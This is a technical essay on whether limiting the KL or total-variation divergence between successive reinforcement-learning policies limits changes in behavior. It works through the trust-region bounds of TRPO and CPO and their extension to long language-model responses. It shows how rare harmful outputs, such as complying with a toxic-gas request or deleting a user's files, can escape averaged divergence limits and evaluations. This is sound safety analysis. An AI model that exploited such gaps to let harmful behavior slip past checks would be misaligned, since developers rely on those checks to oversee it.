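# Can a limit on the divergence between successive policies limit how much behavior changes?

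## Policies, divergences and what counts as a change in behavior

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and the training algorithm makes highly rated actions more likely. Developers use it, among other things, to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Training consists of many updates, and a large update is risky because its data came from the system as it was before the update. Most algorithms therefore keep the updated system statistically close to an earlier version, usually by limiting or penalizing a divergence between the two. A divergence is a number that is zero when both versions assign the same probabilities to actions and grows as those probabilities differ more.

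A limit on the divergence between successive policies would be useful for safety if it also limited changes in behavior. A developer who had tested a model thoroughly and then trained it a little further could argue from the small divergence that the old test results still held. The strength of that argument depends on which divergence the developer uses, which situations they average it over, and what "behavior" means.

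### Policies and scores

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each situation, or state, s. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where the policy draws an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Their measure of a policy's performance is its expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

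$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right]$$

The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the expected return when the first action is a and the policy chooses every later action. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in state s. The advantages in any state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

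For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a prompt x as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The model receives a single reward R(x,y) between 0 and 1 when the response is complete, and performance J(π) is the average reward over prompts and responses.

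As a running example, suppose a user asks an assistant how to make a toxic gas, and every response counts as either a refusal or compliance. The old policy complies with probability 0.001. If a refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0, the old policy's expected score is 0.999, so the advantage of refusing is 0.001 and the advantage of complying is −0.999. After an update, the new policy complies with probability 0.01.

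The small starting probability is realistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled responses to the same queries and found that many queries had a nonzero chance, below 1%, of producing the target behavior. Models occasionally gave useful instructions in response to some prompts that they refused on most attempts.

### Total variation and KL divergence

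Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)| = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)|$$

In the second form, E ranges over all events (sets of outcomes), so TV is the most by which any event's probability can differ. In the example it is ½(0.009 + 0.009) = 0.009. The average of any bounded score also changes by at most TV times the score's range, as *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) sets out. With a score from 0 to 1, the assistant's average can fall by at most 0.009, and here it falls by exactly that. This limit grows with the range. If each compliant answer counts as a loss of a million points, the average falls by 9,000 under the same TV.

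Training algorithms more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The average runs over outcomes drawn from P, the distribution named first, so swapping the two gives a different number. KL(new ‖ old), the new-weighted KL, is 0.01·ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141 nats in the example. KL(old ‖ new), the old-weighted KL, is about 0.0067, less than half as much. Other updates separate the two directions further:

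| Probability of compliance, old → new | TV | New-weighted KL (nats) | Old-weighted KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0141 | 0.0067 |
| 0.001 → 0.99 | 0.989 | 6.78 | 4.59 |
| 0 → 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.0101 |
| 0.001 → 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | infinite |

An assistant that starts doing something it never did before incurs an infinite new-weighted KL, while the old-weighted KL barely registers the change. An assistant that drops an old habit completely shows the reverse. (Language models practically never assign a probability of exactly zero, so real values are large rather than infinite.)

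According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the new-weighted form is the most common penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score imitates human judgments. The penalty pulls the model toward a fixed earlier version, the reference model, and many authors call this form "reverse KL". Some algorithms, including one from Schulman and colleagues, use the old-weighted form to define a trust region, the set of new policies close enough to the old one for its data to remain a usable guide.

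KL limits TV through Pinsker's inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$$

TV is the same in both directions, so the inequality holds with either KL. The old-weighted KL of 0.0067 limits TV to about 0.058, more than six times its true value of 0.009. A developer who knew only the old compliance rate and this KL could guarantee that the new rate was at most 0.059, but this is a weak limit for a behavior that began at a rate of 0.001. Li and colleagues note that the inequality is tight when two distributions differ evenly across the vocabulary and loose when the difference is concentrated in a few tokens.

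When the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's upper bound on total variation (TV) reaches 1 and so excludes nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a bound below 1 for any finite KL divergence. *On f-Divergences* (2018) reports that it becomes the tighter of the two above 1.594 nats.

### From one token to a whole response

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the response is a sum of token log-ratios. Taking the average gives the chain rule for KL:

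$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot|c_t)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|c_t))\big]$$

Here c_t is the context at step t, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far, and contexts are sampled from the first policy in the divergence. Token-level KL adds up over the length of the response. At 0.001 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the TV between the two policies' next-token distributions to about 0.022. Over 1,000 tokens, the KL adds up to 1 nat, and the limit on the TV between their distributions over whole responses rises to 0.71.

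Many reports divide the total divergence by the number of tokens, which can hide where the change happened. Suppose the assistant's first token settles whether it will refuse, the two policies write everything after that token identically, and each response has 200 tokens. The new-weighted KL between responses is still 0.0141 nats, all of it at the first token, but the average per token is 0.00007. Real models show the same unevenness. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared language models with compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of themselves. On grade-school math problems, most tokens were nearly certain and the divergence was concentrated in a few, so the same average KL came with fewer changes in the top-choice token than on ordinary prose. The factor converting the square root of average KL into changed tokens varied fourfold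 across models and text collections.

Nobody computes the KL between whole responses exactly, since the sum runs over every possible string. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to draw responses from the first model and average their log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative although the true KL never is. In the toxic-gas example, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 responses from the new policy complies. Every sampled response is then a refusal, which the new policy makes slightly less likely than the old one did, and the estimate is −0.009 nats instead of 0.0141. The sample most easily misses the rare compliant response, which is the one that matters and contributes all of the positive part of the KL. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by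 computing the exact next-token KL at each sampled context and summing the results. In the example, where the first token determines the response, their method would give the exact KL from a single sample.

### Three meanings of a change in behavior

A change in a model's behavior can mean a change in its average score, such as benchmark accuracy or mean reward. It can also mean a change in the probability of a kind of output across all the prompts the model receives, such as the share of responses that contain dangerous instructions. Or it can mean a change in what the model does on one particular input. Jones and colleagues use a version of this third meaning, the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to one fixed query shows a given behavior.

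Limiting the change in average score does little to limit changes in other measures of behavior, because gains on some inputs can offset losses elsewhere. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with versions that store their numbers at lower precision. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Ordinary version updates have the same effect, and Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give examples from two generations of the Qwen models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model correctly chose the blue whale and the newer one chose the howler monkey. A score can also fail to measure the behavior in question. If the benchmark contains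 only arithmetic, the assistant's compliance rate can change by any amount without affecting the score.

A given amount of divergence also doesn't determine how the score changes. Felicio reports that two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same divergence on the math problems, 0.10 nats per token, and changed nearly the same share of top-choice tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, because at that rate a response of about twenty tokens accumulates 2 nats, and at 2 nats the inequality allows any change.

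The gap between overall frequencies and single inputs matters most for safety. Suppose the toxic-gas request makes up one prompt in a million, and an update raises the probability that the assistant complies with it from 0.001 to 0.99 without affecting any other prompt. The update reverses the assistant's behavior on that prompt but changes the average score and the share of dangerous responses across all prompts by only about one millionth each.

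A limit on TV does limit some changes in behavior. If TV is at most 0.01 on every input, the overall frequency of any kind of output can change by at most 0.01, and so can the average of any score between 0 and 1. Both results also hold if only the average TV over prompts is at most 0.01, provided that the developer measures the frequency and the score over the same prompts. For a single prompt, a limit on the average guarantees only that TV is no more than that limit divided by the prompt's share of the total. An average TV of 0.001 therefore limits the change on a prompt with a 1% share to 0.1. For a one-in-a-million prompt, the same calculation gives 1,000, which rules nothing out because TV cannot exceed 1.

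### Averages, maxima and who picks the inputs

The KL that a developer reports for a language model usually contains two averages, one inside the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The inner average is over outputs, weighted by the policy, and the outer average is over inputs, weighted by a distribution of prompts D. A change can disappear in the outer average because the input is rare, as with the one-in-a-million request, or in the inner average because the output is rare. For example, a tenfold rise in compliance from 0.001 to 0.01 produces a divergence of only 0.0141 nats.

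Replacing the outer average with a maximum deals with rare inputs, because the maximum is the divergence on the worst input. A limit on the average can't replace a limit on the maximum, as Li and colleagues prove. Suppose the two policies differ by 1 nat in one context, which occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. The maximum is 1 however small p is, while the KL between whole responses equals p and shrinks toward zero. Rare outputs are a separate problem, since the tenfold rise in compliance satisfies a limit of 0.02 nats even if that limit holds on every input. Only a stricter divergence, such as chi-squared or max-divergence, puts much weight on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

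The theorem of Schulman and colleagues uses the maximum KL divergence over all states. Limiting that maximum is hard in practice because it would take a separate constraint for every state, so their algorithm limits the average instead. They call this a heuristic, and in their experiments it performed about as well as limiting the maximum.

An average divergence also depends on the choice of D, the distribution over states. When a language model is trained, the developer chooses the prompts, and Amini and colleagues describe the usual practice as reporting the average KL over a corpus of prompts. Within a response, the generating policy determines the states, because each token it writes becomes part of the next state. The algorithm of Schulman and colleagues averages over states that the old policy visited, so it gives no weight to a state that only the new policy reaches.

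After release, users choose the prompts. Jones and colleagues say that an evaluation can miss failures partly because test queries differ from deployment queries. Their method assumes that both come from the same distribution and addresses a second reason, the difference in scale. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Someone who wants the toxic-gas instructions will send that one request rather than prompts drawn at random from the developer's corpus, and will send it again if the assistant refuses. Over 100 independent attempts, the old policy complies at least once with probability 0.095 and the new one with probability 0.63.

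## How a limit on divergence limits the change in performance

In the toxic-gas example, a single decision determines the outcome, so total variation (TV) directly limits the change in the average score. Most policies make many successive decisions, and each one affects which states come next. A small early change can therefore lead the new policy into states that the old one rarely or never visited. The theorems behind trust regions bound the resulting loss in performance using only how much the two policies differ in each state.

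### The performance-difference identity

All of them start from an exact formula that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved. Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one, and A_π the old policy's advantages. Then

$$\eta(\pi') - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The new policy's performance minus the old policy's equals the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages over the states and actions the new policy produces. Each advantage is the expected value of r(s_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is the old policy's value function. In the discounted sum, the term +γV(s_{t+1}) from one step cancels −V(s_{t+1}) from the next, leaving the new policy's return minus V(s₀). The average of V(s₀) is the old policy's performance.

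It helps to group the sum by state. Let d_π′(s) be the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state s, and let Ā(s) be the average of A_π(s,a) when the new policy picks the action. Then

$$\eta(\pi') - \eta(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\,\bar A(s)$$

If Ā(s) is at least zero in every state, the new policy can't be worse than the old one. Schulman and colleagues point out that estimation errors will typically make Ā(s) negative in some states. Whether the update helps then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

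Data from the old policy show how often it visited each state, but not how often the new policy would. The only sure way to learn the new frequencies is to run the new policy, and an optimizer would have to do this for every candidate it considers. In *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization*, Shi, Qi and colleagues (2023) add that the frequencies depend on the policy in such a complicated way that gradient methods are hard to apply to the formula.

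### The surrogate objective

The standard remedy is to keep the formula and substitute the old policy's frequencies for the new policy's:

$$L(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi}(s)\,\bar A(s)$$

This is the surrogate objective. A developer can estimate it from old data by weighting each recorded action by the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s). When the policies coincide, the surrogate and the true performance have the same value and gradient, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. But the equal gradients don't determine how small the step must be. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the intuition for larger steps: similar policies lead to similar states, so the old policy's action values predict the new policy's performance well.

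A two-step example shows what the surrogate leaves out. Suppose an assistant can open a terminal on a user's computer and use it to delete the user's files. The old policy opens the terminal in 10% of sessions and deletes files in 10% of those, so it deletes files in 1% of all sessions. The new policy raises both rates to 20%, so it deletes files in 4% of all sessions.

The surrogate predicts a rate of only 3%. It adds one percentage point for the assistant opening the terminal more often, assuming the old deletion rate in those sessions, and another for the assistant deleting more often, assuming the old number of terminal sessions. The missing point comes from sessions where both changes occur, and equals the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.1. For the toxic-gas request, the surrogate is exact because the user supplies the only state that matters.

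### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted an update that was guaranteed to improve performance. The usual method at the time was greedy. It estimated the value of every action, then switched to the action with the highest estimate in every state. Errors in those estimates can lower performance by up to 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error, or 198 times at γ = 0.99.

Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way. If g is the greedy policy, the new policy follows g with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the guarantee is

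$$\eta(\pi') \ge L(\pi') - \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_g}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad \varepsilon_g = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim g}[A_\pi(s,a)]\big|$$

The surrogate gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so some positive α always guarantees an improvement if g is better on average over the states the old policy visits. But the steps with this guarantee are tiny. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, performance is on the same scale, γ is 0.99 and g's average advantage is 0.1. Kakade and Langford then recommend α = 0.00025, so the new policy follows g about once in 4,000 actions, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Their algorithm stops when it can no longer find an average advantage above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, it stops after at most 7,200 rounds.

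### The proof for arbitrary policies

Training a neural network changes its parameters, which shifts the action probabilities in every state at once rather than producing a mixture of two policies. In the theorem behind trust region policy optimization (TRPO), Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of policies. Let α now be the largest TV between the two policies in any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The proof is as follows.

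1. *Couple the policies.* Run both from the same starting state with shared random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. When two distributions have TV α, an arrangement exists under which the choices differ with probability exactly α. So as long as both runs are in the same state, they part ways with probability at most α per step.
2. *Bound the advantage in one state.* The old policy's advantages average to zero under its own choices, so Ā(s) comes entirely from the occasions when the two policies choose differently. Those have probability at most α, and each replaces one action with another whose advantage differs by at most 2ε. Hence |Ā(s)| ≤ 2αε.
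3. *Bound the chance that the runs have separated.* The probability of at least one disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1−α)^t. Without a disagreement both runs are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error at that step.
4. *Bound the error after a separation.* The two runs may now be in different states. By step 2, the values of Ā in those states differ by at most 4αε. The expected error at step t is therefore at most 4αε(1 − (1−α)^t).
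5. *Sum over time with discounting.* This gives

$$|\eta(\pi') - L(\pi')| \le \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))} \le \frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

The last expression is the penalty in the theorem: the new policy's performance is at least L(π′) minus that amount.

α is squared for the same reason that the point is missing in the terminal example. An error requires one disagreement that brings the new policy to a different state and a second difference in how it acts there. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. It is also squared, because both the chance that the runs have separated and the errors that follow build up over the horizon.

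### Whether the constant is 4 or 2

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem with a 2 where the original has a 4. It defines ε and the maximum TV as Schulman and colleagues do. The 2 is wrong for those definitions, as a small example with two states, X and Y, shows.

The old policy starts in state X and stays there. At every step it chooses with equal probability between an action with reward +1 and one with reward −1. X has a third action, which gives reward +1 and leads permanently to state Y, but the old policy never takes it. In Y, the old policy would also choose between actions with rewards +1 and −1 with equal probability. Its value is therefore zero in both states, each action's advantage equals its reward, and ε = 1. The new policy moves probability α from the −1 action to the third action in X, and from the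 +1 action to the −1 action in Y.

The old policy never visits Y, so the surrogate counts the gain at X but not the loss at Y. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, it predicts a gain of 1.00. The new policy eventually moves to Y and loses there, so its true gain is 0.34, a shortfall of 0.66. This exceeds the 0.495 that a constant of 2 would allow, but is within the 0.99 allowed by a constant of 4. At α = 0.02, the surrogate predicts a gain of 4.0, but the new policy loses 1.3.

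A 2 is correct in two neighboring results, which may explain the slip. One is Kakade and Langford's bound for mixtures, where ε_g is already an average over g's actions and step 2 loses its factor of two. The other is the version that uses KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality replaces α² with half the maximum KL, which turns the 4 into a 2. (Schulman and colleagues used the weaker inequality TV² ≤ KL and kept the 4.)

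These papers use "tight" in two senses. The middle expression in step 5 is tight in the stronger sense that no proof using only α, ε and γ can improve on it, because the shortfall in the two-state example equals it exactly. Kakade and Langford mean something similar when they call their bound tight for all α, and they mention a two-state example without giving it. Later papers, including Qi and colleagues', mean only that the bound holds with equality when the two policies coincide. This weaker property is useful to an optimizer because leaving the policy unchanged always scores zero, so a step that maximizes the lower bound can never reduce performance. But it doesn't show how close the bound is once the policies differ, and the bound would still be tight in this sense if the 4 were replaced with 4,000.

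### How small a step the theorem allows

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, then by step 2 of the proof, Ā is at most 2α in every state, so the gain in the surrogate is at most 2α/(1−γ) = 200α. The penalty is 39,600α².

| Largest TV in any state (α) | Largest possible surrogate gain | Penalty | Best gain the theorem can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
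| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 3.96 | none |
| 0.07 | 14.0 | 194 | none |

At α = 0.01, the penalty is about twice the largest possible surrogate gain, so the theorem can't guarantee any improvement unless α is below about 0.005. The best case in the table is a gain of 0.25, while advantages of 1 at every step could add up to 100. The sharper middle expression in step 5 raises the threshold to about 0.0101. The threshold can't be any higher, because above that value the new policy in the two-state example performs worse than the old one.

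In practice researchers take far larger steps. To guarantee a TV below 0.005 with Pinsker's inequality, a developer would have to keep the KL divergence below about 0.00005 nats in every state. Schulman and colleagues, whose experiments also used γ = 0.99, allowed 0.01 nats, about 200 times as much, and only on average. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a TV of up to 0.07 under Pinsker's inequality, as the last row of the table shows. They acknowledge that the penalty derived from their theorem would make the steps very small, and they replaced it with a fixed limit on the divergence.

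The method nonetheless taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, usually with steady improvement. A closely related method with a fixed penalty coefficient in place of the divergence limit never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. This is good evidence that limiting divergence stabilizes training on such tasks, but not for the theorem's guarantee, which didn't apply at those step sizes. The theorem covers the worst environment compatible with α, ε and γ, and a change in policy presumably lowers performance much less in a walking task than in the two-state trap. The classical bounds are even looser for long language-model responses, and Li and colleagues call them vacuous.

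### Replacing the maximum with an average

A developer can't compute a maximum over all states when nobody can list them. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved a version in which the divergence enters as an average over the states that the old policy visits:

$$\eta(\pi') \ge L(\pi') - \frac{2\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi',\pi)(s)\big], \qquad m = \max_s|\bar A(s)|$$

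The surrogate's error comes from using d_π in place of d_π′, so it can't exceed m/(1−γ) times the sum of the absolute differences between those two distributions. Achiam shows that this sum is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average TV. An average over the old policy's states is enough because the new policy can only leave the old policy's path from a state on that path. It may then stay off that path for the rest of the effective horizon, which accounts for the factor 1/(1−γ) in the bound on the sum.

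This justifies limiting the average, as TRPO's algorithm does, but m still contains a maximum. The penalty now grows in proportion to the average TV instead of its square, because the other factor of TV is now part of m. A limit on the average does nothing to keep m small, since the average leaves out states that the old policy never visits. At γ = 0.99, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if m is below about 1% of the largest advantage, and that must hold in the unvisited states too. Achiam suggests setting m to either a worst-case value, which may make the steps too small, or a reasonable guess, which may let performance fall.

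The second part of the proof also leads to a simpler result that doesn't involve advantages. If the average TV over the old policy's states is D, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on any given kind of action in any given set of states changes by at most D/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and D = 0.0001, no behavior's share can change by more than one percentage point. This limit covers even behaviors that nobody thought to measure, and it comes closer than anything else in this line of work to what a safety argument needs. Its weakness is that it limits the absolute change in a behavior's share, not the relative change, so a behavior that took up a millionth of the old policy's time could take up a hundredth of the new policy's.

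### Limits on a safety cost

The proofs also hold when η measures something undesirable. If the reward is replaced with a cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state, the same argument gives an upper limit on how much the expected cost can rise. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) built a training algorithm on this result in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their motivating case is an industrial robot arm that learns by trial and error and must not damage itself or hurt the people near it.

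Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) maximizes the surrogate for the reward under two conditions. The average KL from the old policy must stay below a limit δ, and the surrogate for the cost must stay below a ceiling c. Since the cost surrogate has an error of its own, the true cost J_C can exceed the ceiling. With Pinsker's inequality, Achiam and colleagues bound the excess:

$$J_C(\pi') \le c + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, m_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

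Here m_C is the counterpart of m for the cost. At TRPO's settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400 times m_C. The performance-difference identity alone implies that no update can raise the cost by more than 100 times m_C, so the bound is vacuous at these settings. It becomes informative only when δ is below about 0.00005, the same threshold as before. If m_C is 1, keeping the excess below 0.1 requires δ to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

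CPO did much better in experiments than one would expect from these numbers. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, they had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it in the two simplest settings. A rival method that adjusts the weight on the cost as it learns usually satisfied the limit by the end of training but broke it along the way. Results with a fixed penalty were very sensitive to its weight. On the circle task with a four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to massive costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

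Part of CPO's success came from a safety margin outside the theorem. In most of the tasks, the algorithm added to the cost a learned prediction of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon. However, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) report in *Embedding Safety into RL* that CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it, because it relies on noisy cost estimates and reacts only when the policy is already close to the limit. In their comparison of ten algorithms on eight simulated tasks, CPO's final policies exceeded the limit overall. Their own method adds a term to the divergence that becomes infinite as the expected cost reaches the limit, so that the trust region contains only safe policies. This rules out violations in theory, but the new term also depends on estimated costs, so the policy can still leave the safe set in practice. Its violations over the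 course of training were nevertheless notably smaller than CPO's.

### The premises

TRPO's theorem assumes that the developer knows every advantage exactly. Schulman and colleagues leave out estimation error for simplicity, and Achiam's 2016 paper includes it. If the advantage estimates in a state are wrong by at most e, the penalty grows by 2e times the TV in that state. An error half as large as the largest advantage can therefore cancel half of the best possible gain. The largest error may be on an action that no one has tried. Kakade and Langford account for sampling error, and their guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It also requires a procedure that reliably finds a better policy. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that Kakade and Langford's algorithm still has no version for function approximators, such as neural networks, that keeps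 the guarantee at every step.

CPO also requires someone to specify the cost. For the robot arm, the designers might specify collisions with people and forget about damage to the products. The upper bound still holds for the damage, but one of its terms is the surrogate for that cost, which nobody computes and the algorithm does nothing to keep low. The damage is then limited only by the general bound, under which any behavior's share of time can change by at most D/(1−γ). Even a well-specified cost enters only as an average over runs. At γ = 0.99, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, an average of 1 could mean a little unsafe behavior in every run or one run in a hundred that is unsafe from start to finish. Milosevic and colleagues name this reliance on averages as a limitation of the whole framework.

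Every average in these theorems is taken over the states that the old policy reaches from the training distribution of starting states. Kakade and Langford regarded this as the fundamental problem with policy-gradient methods, because what a policy does in unlikely states barely affects the performance measure. In one of their examples, ordinary gradient training begins with a policy that spends 20% of its time in a certain state. As training improves the policy elsewhere, that share drops as low as one in ten million, and learning in that state practically stops. They proposed starting training runs from a deliberately broad set of states. If some state is 1,000 times as common in use as in training, the average divergence in use could be up to 1,000 times the average measured in training.

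A limit on the maximum divergence over all states is the hardest premise to satisfy. Schulman and colleagues could enforce it only when balancing a pole on a cart, with a policy of six parameters. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) builds such a limit into an update rule for agents that play Atari games. The rule clips each action's estimated advantage to between −k and k, multiplies the action's old probability by the exponential of the clipped advantage, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The TV between the old policy and this target policy can't exceed tanh(k/2) in any state, visited or not. *Muesli* uses k = 1, which permits a TV of up to 0.46, about 90 times the 0.005 that the theorem could certify at γ = 0.99. The limit also applies only to the target policy, which the network that plays the game learns to imitate. Nothing guarantees that the network matches the target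 in states that training never covers.

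## How tight the bounds are for long language-model responses

The trust-region guarantee already fails at ordinary step sizes when only about 100 steps matter, and a language model's response can run to thousands of tokens. Because the model receives its reward only when the response is complete, developers usually don't discount later tokens (γ = 1). This makes the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) infinite, and Qi and colleagues point out that the classical bound is then undefined. But a response has a finite length T, and a similar proof works with T in place of the effective horizon.

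### Why the error grows with the square of the length

Let ρ_t be the new policy's probability for token t divided by the old policy's, given the same preceding text. The new policy's probability of writing a whole response is the old policy's probability times the product of all T ratios. The surrogate objective replaces the product with a sum, so its predicted change in average reward is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{old}}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t - 1)\Big]$$

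For a two-token response, the exact calculation would use ρ₁ρ₂ − 1, which equals (ρ₁−1) + (ρ₂−1) + (ρ₁−1)(ρ₂−1). The surrogate drops the third term, which is also why it missed one percentage point of file deletions in the terminal example.

A response of 4,096 tokens contains 8.4 million pairs of tokens. Let α be the largest TV between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context, and δ the largest old-weighted KL. The average size of ρ_t − 1 is then at most 2α, so with rewards between 0 and 1 each pair can add at most 4α² to the error. Over all T(T−1)/2 pairs, this gives

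$$|J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) - L| \;\le\; 2T(T-1)\alpha^2 \;\le\; T(T-1)\,\delta$$

The last step uses Pinsker's inequality. The same total covers products of three or more ratios. Li and colleagues evaluate the bound for 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001 nats. It limits the error to 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677, although the reward can't change by more than 1. Doubling the response length makes the bound about four times as large.

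### Three tighter bounds

Li and colleagues split the error at each position into two factors. The first is how much the new policy's choice of token can change the expected reward in a single context, which is at most 2α. The second is the TV between the two policies' distributions over contexts, where a context is everything written before that position. In the classical bound, this second factor grows by α per token and reaches 29 by the last token, although no TV can exceed 1. Capping it at 1 already lowers the bound from 1,677 to 113.8.

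In the *Pinsker-Marginal* bound, the TV between the two distributions over contexts grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of tokens. KL adds up over tokens, so the KL between these distributions at position t is at most (t−1)δ, and Pinsker's inequality limits their TV to √((t−1)δ/2). Summing over positions gives (4/3)T^{3/2}δ, or 35.0.

The distribution over contexts can't have moved further than the distribution over whole responses, so the *Mixed* bound uses the KL between whole responses, K, at every position. The bound is 2T√(δK), which equals 8.2 when K is 0.01. That value of K is an extra assumption, because a maximum of 0.0001 nats per token allows K to be as high as 0.41. At 0.41, the Mixed bound would be 52, worse than Pinsker-Marginal. The lower figure of 4.1 comes from the TV version of the bound, assuming that the largest TV at any token is 0.005 and the TV between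 whole responses is 0.05.

The *Adaptive* bound starts from the exact formula for what the surrogate drops, in which the change at each token is multiplied by the change in everything that follows. For the current token it uses u_t, the average TV at position t over contexts that the old policy produces. Only the later tokens need a maximum:

$$4\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t \cdot \min\Big(1,\ (T-t)\alpha,\ \sqrt{(T-t)\delta/2}\Big)$$

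| Bound | Growth with length | KL values only | KL and TV values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, capped | T for long responses | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | T^{3/2} | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T, for a fixed K | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | depends on the u_t | at most 35.0 | at most 24.7 |

The Adaptive entries assume that every position changes by the maximum amount. If K is only 0.01, as the Mixed entries assume, most positions must change much less. The Adaptive formula then gives at most 5.8 from the KL values alone.

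### Whether a bound of 4.1 is useful

Li and colleagues call their result the first non-vacuous guarantee of improvement for long responses, and they illustrate it with a drop in the bound on the surrogate's error from 1,677 to 4.1. But improvement is guaranteed only when the surrogate predicts a gain larger than the bound. For a reward between 0 and 1, the predicted gain would have to be more than four times the whole range. The bound does rule out some errors, because the surrogate is not confined to the reward's range and its error could in principle exceed 4.1.

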